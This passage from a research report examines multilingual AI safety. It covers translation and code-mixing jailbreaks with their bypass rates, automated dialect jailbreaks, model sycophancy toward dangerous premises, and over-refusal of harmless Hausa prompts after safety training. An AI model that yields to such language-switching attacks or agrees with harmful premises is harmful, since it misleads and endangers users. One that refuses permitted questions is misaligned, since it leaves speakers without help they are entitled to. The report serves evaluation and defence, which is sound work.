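| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate is 10% in both languages, so there is no gap. Yet 90 of the 900 requests with a safe English answer got a harmful answer in translation, which gives a bypass rate of 10%. This looks like a gap because the tester kept only the requests whose English answers happened to be safe, without selecting the translated answers in the same way.

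Real failures are less random than this, since some requests are harder than others. Suppose the model always refuses half the requests and fails on a fifth of the rest, again in both languages. The unsafe rate is still 10%, which leaves 900 safe answers in English. Of those 900 requests, 80 fail in translation, so the bypass rate is 8.9%. Some spurious bypass remains unless the model fails on exactly the same requests every time.

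In Zhang and colleagues' test, Grok was considerably safer in Bengali than in English. If its failures in the two languages were unrelated, about 12% of the requests it answered safely in English would still get a harmful answer in Bengali, which would misleadingly look like a translation bypass.

Counting failures in both directions avoids this mistake. In the table above, 90 requests fail only in translation and 90 fail only in English. A real gap would make the first number larger. In the joint government test, the Canadian annotators compared the two kinds of failure for Cantonese and found them equally likely. Another check is to send the English requests a second time and measure what share of those that first got a safe response now fail. Only a bypass rate above that share is evidence that translation weakens refusals.

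Migone's abstract mentions controls but no correction for chance failures, so the headline rates may include some. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the reported failures. A model would need an unsafe rate of roughly 22% or more in English to produce a bypass rate of 21.9% by chance alone. Only Grok came near that in Zhang and colleagues' test, though Migone's requests may have been harder. Chance failures may also be more common in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models more often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same request.

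Rankings are even less reliable. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same answers in three ways that should all estimate the same thing, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The choice of method matters because each model has its own set of safe English answers. A model that fails often in English may have safe answers only to the requests that are easiest to refuse, which can make its refusals look more reliable in translation.

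### Low rates from models that did not understand

A model's poor command of a language can still hide how weak its refusals are. *TukaBench* sorts replies to harmful requests into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", in which the model misunderstands the request or goes off topic. Switching from English to an African language mainly increased deflections. Refusals became rarer, while the share of harmful answers rose in some models and stayed level or fell in others.

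The open model Aya 101 is an extreme case. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that its unsafe rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%. Annotators in the joint test also saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

This problem has shrunk in commercial models, at least in MultiJail's languages. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer outside English because it hadn't understood the requests. Only 2.2% of its replies showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed its unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. *TukaBench* also found that GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer deflections than GPT-4o in every language tested, so it refused more often. This is good evidence of progress, because a model that had only become more fluent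 could have replaced its deflections with harmful answers.

### Mistranslated requests

Machine translation sometimes changes the request in a safety test or fails to translate it at all. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes translation models that returned something like a refusal when asked to translate a safety test. An audit also found that 1.2% of the checked items were still in English, although they had passed automatic format checks. These items test refusal in English, but the results are recorded under another language.

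Human translation has errors too. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so about 11% were flawed. In one translation, "hot-wiring a car" became "warming a car". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, but a grader who knows the English original could mark the reply as unsafe.

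Across the whole test, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations mattered mostly among the largest request-specific gaps, where six of the top 50 involved a severe mistranslation, compared with two expected by chance. Mistranslation can therefore distort results for single requests, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern in MultiJail. It could matter more in Migone's 78 languages, many of which have far weaker translation software.

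An accurately translated request may still not test what it was meant to test. One request in the joint test used a poem by T. S. Eliot to test for copyright violations. The annotators judged the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired, so a helpful answer was not a violation.

### Errors by model judges

Most large studies rely on model judges, which make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Vij and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those of human annotators.

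| Language | Replies on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Other four, including English | 5% or less |

In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreement between the judge and humans was as large as the gap the test was meant to measure. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge had accepted the reply because of the warning. Wrongly accepting such replies can hide a gap between languages. Suppose humans would accept 90% of replies in English and 78% in Japanese. If the judge agreed with them in English but wrongly accepted another 12% of replies in Japanese, both languages would score 90% and appear equally safe.

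The Canadian annotators also noticed that the judge accepted replies that encouraged a harmful act as long as they contained no detailed steps. StrongREJECT would give such replies a low score for the same reason, while Yong and colleagues would have counted them as harmful. Some of the apparent judge error is therefore disagreement about what counts as harm.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge, and on 300 replies it agreed with human evaluators about safety 93% to 97% of the time. That agreement is high, but the remaining 3% to 7% disagreement is about as large as the unsafe rate of the Claude and GPT models, so small differences between languages in those families are hard to trust. The team found even closer agreement in English (a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, against 0.80 to 0.83 overall) and took it as evidence against a bias toward English. It could equally mean that the judge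 is less reliable in other languages.

### Old public tests

Much of the recent evidence comes from test sets that have been public for years. Deng and colleagues published MultiJail in 2023, and most of its requests come from an Anthropic collection released in 2022. Copies may have entered the web text that models learn from, and a developer could also train a model to refuse these particular requests. The model would then do well on the test without becoming safer in general.

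Training on only the English originals would make English look safer and widen the measured gap, while training on all ten language versions could close the gap on MultiJail but leave it open on new requests. Neither seems to explain Grok's reversal, because the English versions have been public longest, so English results should have improved most.

How much of this has happened is unknown. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the original Llama's average unsafe rate outside English was 3.3% on MultiJail but 15.9% on their new test. The new test covers many more languages and its requests may be harder, but a low rate on requests from 2023, such as MultiJail's, is still weak evidence that a gap has closed.

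## Which languages developers and governments now test

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested models after release. Developers also run safety tests before release, when they can still retrain a model that answers too many harmful requests in some language. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports released with new models. If the pre-release tests leave out a language, the developer may not know how badly refusals fail in it.

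### More languages for knowledge than for safety

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists seven languages in its main test of harmful requests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sent Fable, the version for the general public, single requests from 16 policy areas. None of the seven languages is low-resource by share of Common Crawl. Arabic, Hindi and Korean are medium-resource, and the other four are high-resource.

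Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of requests where the reply did not help with the harm. Subtracting it from 100% gives an unsafe rate.

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Unsafe rate | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 0.34% |

Other companies use the API to build Claude into their own products. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, the model also gets a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes some on safety. These instructions cut the unsafe rate by about 90% and hardly raised over-refusal. A company that builds a chatbot on the API writes its own system prompt, so its users may have weaker protection than people on claude.ai. Neither test included the other safeguards Anthropic applies to its live services, such as real-time monitoring.

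The same card shows that Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's knowledge in at least six times as many languages as it used to test harmful requests. The model averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. The safety test included only one of those ten Indian languages, Hindi, and left out Bengali, a weak spot for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had the same imbalance, with exam scores in 26 languages besides English but safety tests mostly in English.

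Knowledge tests are easier to extend to new languages than safety tests. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, so once the questions are translated, a program can mark the answers in any language. In a safety test, a person or a model judge must decide whether each reply is harmful, and model judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. This may explain why knowledge tests cover more languages, but a model that does well on an exam in Yoruba can probably follow a harmful request in Yoruba too.

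Testing single requests in a new language would only be a start. Anthropic also runs longer conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers toward harm. On the API, 99.30% of Fable 5.1's replies to single requests about suicide or self-harm were harmless. In longer conversations on the same subject, it responded appropriately throughout only 60% of the time, give or take 14 points (94% on claude.ai). The card's description of these conversations does not include their languages.

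### How one score can conceal a weak language

The 94.67% is a pooled score, meaning that it combines the results from all seven languages. If language i supplies a share wᵢ of the requests and has an unsafe rate uᵢ, the pooled unsafe rate is

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₇u₇

An unsafe rate cannot be below zero, so the highest rate any one language could have is U / w, where w is that language's share of the requests. The card does not give the shares. If each language's share is one seventh, all three of these invented patterns produce the API result.

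| Pattern | Unsafe rate in each of six languages | Unsafe rate in the seventh | Pooled unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weak language | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| One weak language | 3.0% | 19.3% | 5.3% |
| All failures in one language | 0% | 37.3% | 5.3% |

The last pattern is very unlikely, since some requests are hard to handle in any language. The middle pattern is more plausible. Under it, speakers of the seventh language would get harmful answers to nearly one in five harmful requests, but the published score would be the same as if the model were equally safe in all seven languages.

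A pooled score close to 100% leaves less room for differences between languages. If the seven languages had equal shares of the claude.ai test, none could have an unsafe rate above 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%. Fable 5.1 also scored 100% on claude.ai for single requests about suicide and self-harm, so it did not fail in any language in that test. But the test did not cover Thai or Swahili, the languages in which ChatGPT tended to answer Deng and colleagues' self-harm question unsafely.

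If the seven languages had unequal shares of the requests, one with a small share could have a higher unsafe rate. For example, if half of the requests were in English and the other six languages split the rest equally, each of the six would have a one-twelfth share. The unsafe rate in one of them could then be as high as 64% on the API and 5.6% on claude.ai.

Pooling also makes it harder to see what changed from one model to the next. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was 1.67 points lower than that of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Anthropic traced most of the drop to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported another rate slightly below Opus 5's and again attributed the difference mainly to illegal substances. A breakdown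 by language would help anyone trying to fix the model, as these breakdowns by subject do. If the whole 1.67-point drop had come from one of seven equally weighted languages, the rate in that language would have fallen by nearly 12 points.

Anthropic could publish a separate score for each language without running a larger test. Its reported margin of error for Fable 5.1's pooled rate on the API is 0.73 points. A single language would have about a seventh of the replies, so its margin would be roughly √7 times as wide, or 1.9 points. That is precise enough to reveal a language ten points behind the others.

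Separate scores matter more as the number of languages grows, because each language has less influence on the average. Fable 5.1 would still average 94.0% on Global MMLU if it scored 95.1% in 41 languages and 50% in the other. Adding Yoruba to the safety test would therefore tell the public little about the model's safety in Yoruba unless Anthropic published the Yoruba score separately.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. At that pace, most people may have stopped using a model by the time outside testers publish the weaknesses they found in it, so the languages in a developer's own tests matter a good deal.

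### Published results and promises

Governments have published safety results by language, though only for models that were already public. The joint test by Singapore, Japan and other governments used more than 6,000 translated prompts and gave separate results for ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organized a red-teaming challenge with over 350 participants from nine Asian countries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports that participants got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. The challenge tested for bias, not refusals, but it shows that people who know a region can find problems specific to its communities that a translated English test could easily miss.

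AILuminate, the best-known shared safety test from industry, covers fewer languages. It is run by MLCommons, a consortium that maintains common benchmarks for AI systems, and tests models in 12 areas of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of July 2026 the test covered Chinese, English and French, and MLCommons planned to add Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Tamil. The three existing languages are all high-resource and are also in Anthropic's test. Malay and Tamil would extend its coverage the most, since both are low-resource by share of Common Crawl.

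Other efforts are still promises. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, developers recognized a need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the commitments does not specify which languages, how many or by when. Without these details, it would be hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitment, because it could claim progress after adding one medium-resource language to its tests or publishing another exam score in Yoruba.

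The need was already recognized. The Forum points out that the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, listed multilingual safety as a shared international priority, and that the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as underdeveloped. The 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues had also documented the neglect.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposed tiers

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the most specific proposal so far for deciding which languages to test. It applies only to misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or advanced cyberattacks. Public tests for these dangers are especially concentrated in English. The Forum also writes that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover a handful of high-resource ones. It gives no figures, but its members include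 companies that do this training.

There are more than 7,000 spoken languages, and no developer can test all of them thoroughly. The Forum therefore suggests three tiers of coverage:

| Coverage | Languages |
|---|---|
| Full | high-priority languages |
| Basic | additional languages |
| A minimum safety floor, with targeted research | low-resource languages |

These tiers describe how much testing a language gets, unlike the resource tiers that researchers base on Common Crawl. Developers would choose high-priority languages by considering how many people speak a language, whether dangerous groups use it, how much it adds to the range of language families and scripts, and how many resources are available in it. The last criterion could lower the priority of the languages that most need testing. Bengali, for example, should be high priority because it has many native speakers, but its shortage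 of text and specialists could move it down to the minimum floor. The Forum does not define how safe a model would have to be to meet that floor.

The Forum recommends covering more languages in jailbreak and other adversarial tests than in tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can choose any language, however few people speak it. Scots Gaelic, for example, would rank near the bottom by number of speakers, yet it was one of the languages in which GPT-4's refusals failed most often in 2023.

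The Forum also wants these tests to go beyond refusals and measure uplift, which is whether the model gives someone a dangerous ability they could not have got without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, such as what the same person could find with a web search in their own language. An answer that repeats what English websites already explain gives an English reader little uplift. It may give more to someone who reads only a language with few technical websites, although translation software narrows that difference. Testing only in English can also underestimate a model's abilities, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages.

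Tests of this kind are hard to build. Each language needs native speakers who are also experts in fields such as biology or computer security. The test questions can contain dangerous details, which could leak through any translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles them. Export controls may also restrict who can see the questions in other countries. Machine translation, the cheapest way to cover more languages, can therefore be a security risk.

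These obstacles are much smaller for everyday harms such as fraud or self-harm, because the test questions contain no weapons secrets. Developers still need native speakers to check translations and grades, but a shortage of Yoruba-speaking biologists doesn't justify leaving Yoruba out of a fraud test.

Several of the Forum's other recommendations would also help with everyday harms. It advises developers to report results by language and type of harm instead of relying on one combined score, to report how often graders disagreed, and to check model judges in each language before trusting them. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published eight weeks later, gives one rate for seven languages. Anthropic broke no promise by doing this, since the advice is voluntary and concerns weapons and cyberattacks, while the company's 16 policy areas are much broader.

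The Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. When a chatbot fails in a language other than English, the cause may be the model, the filters around it or both, and each needs a different fix. Comparing Anthropic's results for the API and claude.ai shows how much the system prompt helps, but Anthropic left its production safeguards out of both tests, so the comparison can't show whether those safeguards work less well in Hindi than in English.

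The Forum advises developers to keep the most sensitive tests private and replace them regularly. This makes it less likely that a model has trained on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or the quality of their translations. The Forum therefore recommends that developers publish their methods, the assumptions behind each language version and the overall results, but keep the questions secret. Publishing seven unsafe rates, one for each language, instead of a single combined rate would follow this advice because it would reveal none of the questions.

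## What native speakers meet in ordinary use

Most of the experiments so far, even those in Deng and colleagues' "unintentional" scenario, used requests written to make a model misbehave. A parent asking about a child's illness, or someone who feels suicidal, writes something quite different. Several studies since 2025 have tested questions closer to these. Models gave unsafe answers in these tests, but none of the studies identified a person who came to harm. Harm to users is an inference from the test results, and it is better supported for some kinds of question than for others.

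### Poisons described as food in Hausa

*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) tested a small open model from OpenAI in Hausa, which has over 100 million speakers in West Africa. When Inuwa-Dutse asked about the health benefits of Fiya-fiya, a local insecticide, and Shinkafar Bera, a local rat poison, the model described both as healthy food. In a survey of 61 people, 98% said the products were toxic, and the rest did not know them.

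The printed replies suggest that the model had not learned the product names. It described the insecticide as an edible leaf and the rat poison as a kind of locust. Inuwa-Dutse blames too little safety training in Hausa, but more refusal training might not have helped, since a model should not normally refuse to answer whether a product is healthy. The model needed to identify the products correctly or say that it could not.

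The study can't show how often an ordinary user would get such an answer, because Inuwa-Dutse was trying to make the model fail. His prompts began neutrally and then introduced a misleading premise. The questions about the poisons assumed that the poisons had benefits. The paper reports that the failures recurred on every run, but doesn't give the number of questions or any results in English. Inuwa-Dutse also claims that thanking the model in Hausa weakened its safeguards, but he didn't test the same prompts without the thanks.

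The survey shows how bad the error was, but people who know that a product is poison are unlikely to eat it on a chatbot's advice. The danger is greater when people ask because they don't know the answer, as is often the case with questions about illness.

### Medical questions

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared clinical answers from six models in English and Hausa. Five were small enough to run on local hardware, and the sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The small models gave harmful answers in 5% of English cases and 38% of Hausa cases. The frontier model gave none in either language.

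The small models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, on a scale where a negative score means a harmful answer. Sickle cell disease, which is especially common in Nigeria, was their best topic in English and their worst in Hausa. Two models adapted for medicine lost their advantage in Hausa. Another sometimes replied in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa.

This is stronger evidence than the poison example because it has an English comparison and a failure rate, and because people plausibly ask chatbots about illness. It also suggests that a Hausa speaker's risk depends heavily on which model they use. A clinic with a poor internet connection may have little choice but to run a small one.

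### People in crisis

Many people who might turn to a chatbot in a mental health crisis have few alternatives. According to *Between Help and Harm*, sub-Saharan Africa has less than one psychiatrist per 500,000 people.

Published tests of how chatbots reply to suicidal people in low-resource languages are hard to find. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) covers Bengali and Thai among its six languages, but it tests whether models can detect depression and suicidal thoughts in a text, and a model that detects them could still reply badly. The data for testing replies is also missing. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no self-harm data in Hausa, and none in Swahili that native speakers had written from scratch.

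Oppong and colleagues give one relevant example, in which a model called AfriqueQwen replied to a self-harm question in Twi with repeated fragments of text. The same model gave a harmful answer in English, so the Twi reply was arguably less dangerous, but it offered no help.

Other studies of crisis replies found problems that don't depend on language. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the chatbots tested gave US emergency numbers. When the researchers supplied a location, only just over half gave the right number. A Hausa speaker in Nigeria could therefore get a useless number from a chatbot that writes perfect Hausa. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, possibly because the chatbots had become too cautious.

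A single reply can also both help and harm the user. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that chatbots increasingly urge users to seek support while still supplying the dangerous material. The model judge in the joint government test often accepted such replies, so automatic grading could miss them in the conversations where they matter most.

### Agreement with dangerous premises

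People also bring opinions and plans to chatbots, and a model can do harm by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six open models and 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and had them translated. The models made about 1.1 million choices in total.

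For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, rather than having the models write their own. They then compared the probability per token that the models gave each reply, as Zhao and colleagues did for their reward gap. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply was more probable.

| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14 languages) | Nearly absent from fine-tuning (5 languages) |
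|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The tiers differ from those based on Common Crawl. Hindi, for instance, counts as low-resource here, and the last column includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, agreed no more often in the low-resource tier, which includes several of those languages, than in the high-resource tier. Its rate nearly tripled in the last column, so its good results seem to depend on which languages its training covered.

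Shah and colleagues describe the high rates as models colluding with the user, but confusion could explain much of the increase. If the two replies were equally probable as text, a model that understood neither would choose the agreeing one about half the time. The highest averages in the table are only a little above 50%. On dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, some models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time. Those rates are harder to explain by chance, though wording that made the agreeing replies more probable could have contributed.

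The gap between the first and last columns was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones, so the models had no extra protection on the dangerous ones. This doesn't show whether a Khmer speaker would see the agreement, because a model that prefers one prewritten reply to another might write neither.

### A slur and a war in Persian

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested the replies that people see from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. For *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026, its researchers wrote eight questions about antisemitism and that year's war with Iran, worded as a regular user who had come across conspiracy theories might ask them. They asked each chatbot every question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL reports 800 replies, although that design gives 640.

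ADL judged the English replies better for every chatbot. One question used a Persian adjective that translates roughly as "Jewlike". Gemini called the word antisemitic in English but rarely did so in Persian, where it usually treated the question as one about geopolitics. The word is common in everyday Persian, and ADL suggests that the models' training data included many uses of it but few texts explaining what is wrong with it. Grok firmly rejected a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of the US president in English, but hedged in Persian.

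The English and Persian replies also differed in ways unrelated to slurs. ChatGPT's English replies contained nearly 300 links and its Persian replies none. Gemini's English replies discussed the war by name, while some of its Persian ones treated it as hypothetical. ADL does not know why, but the chatbots may have searched the web more often for English questions, which would explain both the missing links and the outdated replies about the war.

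The study gives no failure rates, so it can't show how much worse the Persian replies were. The researchers read most of the replies in machine translation, which can flatten tone, and had a native speaker check 20. Still, the study tested leading chatbots on questions that people plausibly asked during a war. ADL calls Persian a lower-resource language, but it is medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl, so weaker answers are not limited to languages with very little text.

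### Harms that translated tests miss

An English safety test translated into Hausa would not include a question about Shinkafar Bera, and one translated into Persian would probably not include that adjective. Translated tests also miss local ethnic tensions. In Inuwa-Dutse's test, the model invented a history of conflict between Hausa and Fulani people over bad breath, which could inflame real tensions in Nigeria.

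In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built a test from local material for seven Southeast Asian countries. Native speakers listed 1,338 topics, including customs, taboos and beliefs, and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in their own language and in English. A separate set contains requests for content that encourages things people in each country should not do.

Four annotators labelled each item in that set, and they often disagreed. Thai law, for example, bans insulting the royal family but not criticizing it, yet some Thais find even criticism unacceptable. When there was no clear majority, the researchers labelled the item "sensitive" rather than safe or harmful.

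They then tested guard models and general chatbots acting as filters. On translated general prompts, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Scores were about 36 points lower on the prompts about local prohibitions than on the general prompts, and the gap was just as large when both sets were in English. The filters apparently lacked knowledge of the countries more than of the languages.

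Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe, and the score tends to be lower when fewer items count as harmful. When they tested the filters on replies and counted sensitive ones as harmful, the drop was still large, at 21 points.

One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, misclassified more than 99% of harmful replies to harmless questions. The Hausa answers about poison fit this pattern, so a similar filter would probably have let them through.

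Telling a filter to consider local norms helped only if the filter had already learned something about them. The instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points in the local languages, but GPT-4o's score fell by 1.5 points.

Laws differ between countries too. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used local laws as one source of test items about crime in 12 languages. It combined native material with translations. When a language model translated on its own, reviewers found errors in 71% of a Bengali sample and 36% of a Malay one. After automatic corrections and human editing, the rates were 12% and 3%.

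### Mixed languages

A native speaker may combine two or more languages in a single sentence, as many multilingual people do. Linguists call this code-mixing or code-switching. Lemofouet and colleagues note in their review that it is a normal way to communicate in Africa. Onuoha and colleagues describe a collection of Kenyan political posts with 6,345 in mixed language and 211 in Swahili alone. In another Kenyan collection, about 8% of the passages were purely Swahili.

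Neither figure gives the share of chatbot messages that mix languages. The first collection may have been selected for mixed posts, and the second could include plain English. But a safety test written entirely in standard Swahili misses much of what Kenyans write.

Mixing languages can also weaken refusals. The review cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which harmful requests in mixed languages got past GPT-4's refusals up to 40% of the time. They were studying an attack, but someone in Nairobi who writes as they speak also sends a model mixed-language text.

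Mixed language is a poor warning sign where people ordinarily write that way. Suppose a service in Kenya receives 10,000 messages, of which 6,000 mix languages and 10 of those are harmful. A filter that blocked all mixed messages would stop the 10 harmful ones, along with 5,990 harmless ones. People would also learn to avoid their normal way of writing. A filter needs to classify messages by what the sender is requesting, which requires training on ordinary mixed text, as LionGuard 2's developers did with Singlish.

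### Refusals and replies that help nobody

Speakers of the same languages also get too little help with harmless questions. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Hausa. They then trained it on refusals and other safe answers in Hausa, using 3,000 human-corrected examples either alone or with 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. They trained some versions further with direct preference optimization (DPO). All five versions scored 100% for refusing harmful prompts.

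| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality of replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| 3,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

The last two columns give half credit for partly helpful or medium-quality replies. The AI model Gemini did all the grading and rated 96.2% of the original model's replies to harmful prompts as poor Hausa. The researchers also found that the original model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. Its perfect score therefore reflects weak Hausa more than an ability to refuse.

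Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused only 28.8% of harmful requests in six other low-resource languages. Much of the difference from the Hausa study probably comes from how the studies counted refusals. The judge in the Hausa study labeled each reply either "safe" or "unsafe", so an incoherent reply could count as a refusal.

Training made the refusals more fluent, but the version trained on 3,000 examples refused two in five harmless prompts. No version scored above 26% for helpfulness. For people asking everyday questions in Hausa, needless refusals and unhelpful answers are a more common problem than a model failing to refuse a harmful request.

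Inconsistency and excessive caution also appear in larger languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused too many harmless prompts in low-resource scripts. Safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, this sounds worse than it is, because a 16% chance in each language of a verdict different from the usual one, independent of the other languages, would produce it.

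In Ning and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had fewer safety failures in Arabic and Thai than in English. But it was highly oversensitive in both languages, so their speakers were more likely to have a harmless question treated as dangerous.

### From unsafe answers to harm

An estimate of how many harmful answers speakers of a language receive needs four quantities:

harmful answers = users × questions per user × share of questions that carry a risk × rate of harmful answers to those questions

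The studies above measure only the last of these, and mostly for questions that researchers chose. Suppose a million people used chatbots in Hausa, each asked 100 questions a year, and one question in a thousand was about a serious medical problem. That would be 100,000 risky questions a year. At the small models' rate of 38%, 38,000 of them would get harmful answers. If everyone used the frontier model, the number might be close to zero. With a tenth as many users, the small models would give 3,800 harmful answers.

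The number of people who speak a language is not a reliable measure of how many use AI in it. Bilingual Hausa speakers, for example, may switch to English or French because the answers are better. If they do, the people who still use Hausa would tend to be those who can't use English or French, and they would also be less able to check an answer against English sources.

Which models people use also matters. Shah and colleagues argue that poor internet access and limited computing power will push many speakers of low-resource languages toward small open models. In the Hausa medical test, the small models gave the harmful answers. But Shah and colleagues give no usage figures, and free versions of commercial chatbots may reach more people. Chatbot companies could help show which models people use by publishing the number of conversations in each language. Those counts would still leave out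 open models that people run themselves, and they would not show how many users acted on a harmful answer.

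## Attack technique or coverage gap?

An English speaker using translation software and a native Bengali speaker can send a chatbot the same Bengali sentence and get the same harmful answer. Nobody has measured how much harm either group causes or suffers, so there is no data on harm to help decide whether to call that answer a jailbreak or a coverage gap. The choice of name still affects which failures developers look for and which fixes they accept.

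### The case for calling it an attack

Yong and colleagues argued much of this case in 2023. Google's translation service already covered 77 low-resource languages at almost no cost, so an attacker didn't need to know the language or anything about AI. Developers have to defend every language a model can handle because an attacker needs only one that they neglected. The harm can also reach people who don't speak the language. If someone uses a chatbot's Zulu answers to plan a fraud, the victims may speak only English.

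The Frontier Model Forum reasons similarly about weapons and cyberattacks. It treats translation, mixed languages and unusual scripts as extra channels for an attacker, much like images in a model that accepts them. For harms this severe, one useful answer may matter more than thousands of failures to refuse requests about petty crime.

An attack has to give the attacker something useful, though, and answers in languages a model writes poorly often don't, as Souly and colleagues found with GPT-4's Scots Gaelic. Defenders of the attack reading can reply that this protection will disappear as models learn to write these languages better. That is plausible, and it would be dangerous if a model became fluent in a language before it learned to refuse harmful requests in it, but refusals may improve too. Among *TukaBench*'s African languages written in the Latin alphabet, those with more resources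 had both fewer harmful answers and fewer misunderstandings. Amharic, which has its own script, didn't fit the pattern.

Skilled attackers have other methods, so they may gain little from the choice of language. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. Plain translation into Shanghainese or Cantonese got harmful answers to at most 4% of them. An automated jailbreak got harmful answers to at least 98%, and it worked as well in standard Mandarin as in the dialects. Translation matters more for unskilled attackers, who might otherwise give up after a refusal in English.

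### The case for calling it a coverage gap

A person who writes to a chatbot in Hausa because they speak Hausa isn't using a trick, and had no say in which languages its developers left out.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) calls this an equity failure. The "Dual Curse" is that speakers of low-resource languages get answers that are more harmful and less useful. Of the 207 safety studies the paper reviewed, only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

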